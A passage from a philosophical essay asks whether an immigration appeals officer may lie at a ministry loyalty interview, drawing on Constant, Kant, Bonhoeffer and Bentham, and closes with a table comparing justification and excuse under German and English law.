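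Defenders can reply that Joe did not make Sally ill, and that leaving someone unaided is different from harming her. This is a good defense of the officer who refuses to lie for the applicants. It is a much weaker defense of the officer who lies for herself, because she is doing something to the ministry, not just failing to help it. If the multiplier also applied to harming, a man who need not spend his savings to save a stranger would be permitted to kill a stranger to get the same sum. So the permission supports declining to lie for other people better than it supports lying for oneself.

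### What the ministry is entitled to know

The strength of the case against deceiving depends on why the ministry is asking. In version C it has a good reason, because it answers to parliament and the public for how its staff decide appeals, and it cannot supervise an officer whose standard it does not know. MacIntyre points out that a successful liar deceives people about her own beliefs and intentions as well as about her subject. Here the subject of the lie is the officer's beliefs, which are what her supervisors most need to know about her.

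Her own convictions will not justify much deception when weighed against a claim like that. They are unlikely to justify even one lie if she can resign, because the lie then spares her only what she would lose by resigning.

Other people's safety can justify more deception, though the amount still matters. One false answer that keeps a file on her desk overnight and saves a man from execution is easy to defend. Ten years of false reports that spare two people a year are harder to defend, partly because the ministry may make further mistakes by relying on each report. And a lie that throws suspicion on her colleague Tomas harms someone who had no part in the danger, so her plea of necessity begins to look like Dudley's.

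If the ministry has no right to ask, the case against lying to it is much weaker, and a smaller interest is enough to justify the lie. Laurence Thomas argues in *Being Moral and Handling the Truth* (2014) that a person may lie in reply to certain outrageous questions, which he calls egregiously "morally infelicitous", even if no life is at stake. He thinks a society would not be at all stable if people could get the truth merely by asking such questions. He sets strict limits on the permission, but it extends to people who lie for their own sake, and he adds that in rare cases the liar is sacrificing herself.

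Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a Lutheran pastor whom the Nazis arrested in 1943 and later hanged, gave an example in an essay he began in prison. A teacher asks a boy in front of the class whether his father often comes home drunk. The father does, but the boy says no. Bonhoeffer thought the boy had lied, but he blamed the teacher, who had no right to pry into the family. A more experienced child might have found an answer that was neither false nor a betrayal.

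Like the boy, the officer in version B decides nothing, so the ministry has little use for her answer except to choose whom to retrain. But the boy is protecting his father and cannot leave the classroom, while she is protecting only herself and can resign.

If she cannot leave, she stands to lose 100 units instead of 30. The ministry also has a weaker claim to the truth, because it will use the truth to lock her up until she agrees with it. An employer may ask how an officer weighs evidence, but it has no right to use the answer that way. One lie to the interviewer then seems proportionate, especially if the course works by exhaustion and damages her ability to judge for herself. Framing her colleague Tomas would still be disproportionate, since the ministry's misconduct does not weaken his claims.

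### The murderer at the door

All this weighing assumes that a lie can be more or less wrong, which MacIntyre describes as a matter of long dispute. Some writers hold that a lie is wrong because it damages the trust people need in one another, and that preventing a greater harm can outweigh that damage. Others, including Augustine and Kant, hold that a lie is an offence against truth itself and that nothing can outweigh it.

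The best-known argument between the two sides began with Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-born French liberal. In *Des réactions politiques* he attacked an unnamed German philosopher who had said it would be a crime to lie to murderers asking whether a friend was hiding in one's house. Constant thought that an absolute duty of truthfulness would make society impossible, but that society would collapse just as surely if people threw the duty away. He wanted a principle that explained how to apply it:

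1. A duty in one person corresponds to a right in another.
2. So we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it.
3. Nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.
4. So we do not owe it to the murderers.

Constant's "others" most naturally means people other than the one who asks. That includes whoever has to answer, so his principle could cover a person who lies to protect herself. But the principle as he states it is too broad. A witness's honest evidence harms a burglar if it sends him to prison, yet the court surely has a right to it. Constant needs to say that nobody has a right to a truth that will harm others *wrongfully*. The officer and her ministry disagree about that, since she thinks many of the deportations are wrongful and the ministry thinks they are lawful. Constant hoped his principle would leave nothing arbitrary, but someone still has to decide which harms are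 wrongful, and the person who lies makes that decision first.

Kant assumed that he was the German philosopher and replied in 1797 with *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He considered only cases where a person cannot avoid answering yes or no. An officer who can refuse to answer and resign has an honest alternative that Kant's householder lacks. If she cannot resign, and silence would count as an admission, she is in the householder's position.

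Kant asked whether a person unjustly forced to answer may lie, or even must, to prevent a crime against "him or some one else". He answered no in both cases. He agreed that the lie does no wrong to the man who forces the answer, but he held that it wrongs mankind, because the liar does what he can to make statements in general unbelievable, and every contract depends on people believing them. He also denied that truth is a possession we can grant to one person and refuse to another.

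Kant also distinguished harming someone from wronging him. A householder who truthfully says that his friend is inside may harm the friend, but Kant called this harm an accident, because the householder had to speak, had a duty to speak truthfully, and so was not free to choose otherwise. The friend cannot complain, because nobody has a right to demand that another person lie for his benefit. If Kant is correct, the applicants in version C have no right to demand that the officer lie for them, and she cannot have a duty to do so.

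Kant also considered a case in which the householder lies that his friend has gone out, not knowing that the friend really has slipped away. The murderer leaves, happens to meet the friend in the street and kills him. Kant held the liar responsible for the death, even before a civil court. He thought nobody could blame a householder who told the truth, since neighbours might then have caught the murderer searching the house.

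It seems perverse to hold a householder responsible if his lie leads to a death in the street that he had no reason to expect, but not if his telling the truth leads to a killing in the house that he had every reason to expect. Kant would reply that the truth-teller did his duty and the liar did not. That is consistent, but it means the story already assumes a duty to tell the truth and so cannot support one.

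Kant's claim about mankind is better, but it does not seem to describe what happens. People who hear that a man lied to save his friend from a murderer do not usually stop believing his promises. Kant did not rely on such effects. He thought that a person who makes exceptions to truthfulness has adopted a principle of making them, and that this is worse than wronging any particular individual. The officer does have such a principle, which is to tell the truth unless she judges that something more important is at stake. Colleagues who knew this would have to wonder, whenever she told them something important, whether she was making an exception.

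### Guarding one's own innocence

Bonhoeffer found Kant's conclusion about the householder grotesque. He thought that a man who answers the murderer truthfully to keep his conscience clean has put his own innocence ahead of his responsibility for his friend. Bonhoeffer discussed the case in his unfinished *Ethics*, which he wrote while working for German military intelligence as cover for his part in the resistance. Puffer (2019) notes in *Three Rival Versions of Moral Reasoning* that Bonhoeffer was inventing travel diaries for his intelligence reports in the same period.

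If this is right, honesty can be the self-regarding choice and deception the other-regarding one. Bonhoeffer made a similar point at the end of 1942 in an essay that appears in German History in Documents and Images' *Who Can Resist Temptation?*. Some people, he wrote, escape from public conflict into "private virtuousness". They have to ignore the injustice around them and stay silent about it, and they can think themselves blameless only by deceiving themselves. The prison doctor who resigns and never mentions the punishment cells again would be an example. She keeps her integrity, but her choice leaves the men in the cells worse off.

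Whether the charge is fair to Kant depends on which of his reasons we consider. In the reply to Constant, the householder tells the truth because everybody needs to be able to rely on statements, which is hardly selfish. But Jens Timmermann observes that the scope and basis of truthfulness vary across Kant's works. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant treats lying as a violation of a duty to oneself, which is closer to the concern Bonhoeffer attacked. His example is a servant who follows orders and says that his master is not at home. The master slips out and commits a crime that the watchman sent to arrest him would have prevented. Kant holds the servant partly to blame, and the servant's conscience accuses him.

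The charge also fails against anyone who refuses to lie out of respect for the people she is talking to, because she is thinking about them rather than her own innocence.

Bonhoeffer does not support the officer in version B. His responsible person is ready to sacrifice reason, principles, conscience and virtue when God calls him to act. The officer wants to sacrifice honesty to keep her principles, and no neighbour benefits. By Bonhoeffer's standard, she is still looking after herself when she lies, even though she has no way out.

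Bonhoeffer did not say that a person who lies for someone else has done nothing wrong, either. In the *Ethics*, the liar takes on guilt for the other person's sake, and in the 1942 essay he writes of God's forgiveness for those who become sinners by acting responsibly. His view fits neither of the criminal defences, because the liar ought to act and is still guilty. Puffer argues, however, that the idea of actively embracing guilt was a short-lived thought experiment, which Bonhoeffer criticised and revised in later chapters, and that it was not the basis for his part in the plot against Hitler.

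### Officials who meant well

Bonhoeffer saw a danger in his own position. The same essay describes a man who values the necessary deed more than a pure conscience. This man will accept something bad to avoid something worse, and may become unable to see that what he avoided would have been better.

Constant would have lied to the murderers without hesitation, but he condemned officials who said they enforced unjust laws only to make them milder. In a passage that the Institut Coppet reprints, he recalled people who said this in a terrible time, claiming that others would have done more harm with the same power. He called this a lying bargain in which everyone haggled with his conscience and every degree of injustice found someone to carry it out. By the same reasoning, he argued, such a person could become the executioner of the innocent on the pretext that he would strangle them more gently.

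This is compatible with what he said about the murderers. The householder who misleads them does nothing else to his friend, whereas the officials carried out the injustice themselves. The officer in version C is like the householder when she lies at the interview, but she becomes more like the officials, or Weizsäcker, if she refuses extra applicants to hide the lie.

A person who lies for herself has less room to go wrong in this way. Once she is safe, she has no further need to deceive anyone, and the harm she can cite to justify lying is limited to what one person can lose. Someone who lies for others can always find more people to protect. If one lie spares 2 applicants a year, a forged training record for Tomas might spare 2 more, and a secret network of officers might spare hundreds. She may also question herself less because she isn't acting for her own benefit. Other people will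 admire her more readily, so they will find it harder to stop her.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, described what happens when many people deceive for humane reasons. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, he argued that using the death penalty against public opinion "makes perjury appear meritorious, by founding it on humanity". English jurors would swear that stolen goods were worth 39 shillings when the thief would have been hanged for stealing 40 shillings' worth. They gained nothing by it and saved many lives. But Bentham pointed out that everyone involved in enforcing the law was replacing the legislator's will with his own. Convictions became arbitrary, people learned to despise the law, and criminals were encouraged by their better chances of escaping punishment.

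It would be harsh to tell the jurors that they should have let the thieves hang. Bentham objected mainly to the penalty, which a legislature could have abolished to stop the perjury. But his point about arbitrariness applies to the officer. Two applicants with equally balanced evidence will get different results if only one happens to reach an officer who secretly follows the old standard.

Her opponents can make the same argument. Suppose a new government tells the ministry to give applicants the benefit of the doubt, and an officer believes this lets in torturers who will hurt other refugees. He lies at his loyalty interview so that he can keep refusing applicants, solely to protect strangers. If an other-regarding purpose were enough, he would be as justified as she is. She can answer that he is wrong about the torturers, and she may be right. But then her justification depends on the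 facts about who will suffer, and she needs evidence that would persuade someone who did not already share her convictions. An officer who lies only to avoid a locked retraining centre does not need to win that argument, because even people who think her views are mistaken can understand why she didn't want to go.

Whether the officer has a justification or an excuse in each version depends on these points about need and weight, as well as on whom she protects. The verdicts below mainly follow the German *Criminal Code*, which limits both justification and excuse to dangers that the person could not otherwise have averted. They also give the English position on excuse for comparison. Kant would have denied that she was justified in any version.

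| Version | Justification | Excuse | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: prison for admitting her convictions | Possible, but only if a court will treat imprisonment under a valid law as an evil | Yes in Germany, unless she had to accept the danger as an official; doubtful in England | The lie protects her liberty. Her convictions would survive in prison. |
| B: retraining, and she decides no appeals | No | No | She can resign and keep her convictions, so the lie saves only her post. |
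| B with the exit closed | Possible if the course would damage her ability to judge and the ministry has no right to impose it | Yes in Germany, with the same exception for officials; no in England | No honest answer saves her convictions, but the German excuse depends on her confinement. |
| C: retraining, and she still decides appeals | Possible if the lie spares people serious and wrongful harm that her resignation would not | No in Germany; arguable in England if applicants in her care face death | The applicants cannot protect themselves by her resigning, but a good successor removes most of her need to lie, and the ministry has a fair reason to ask. |
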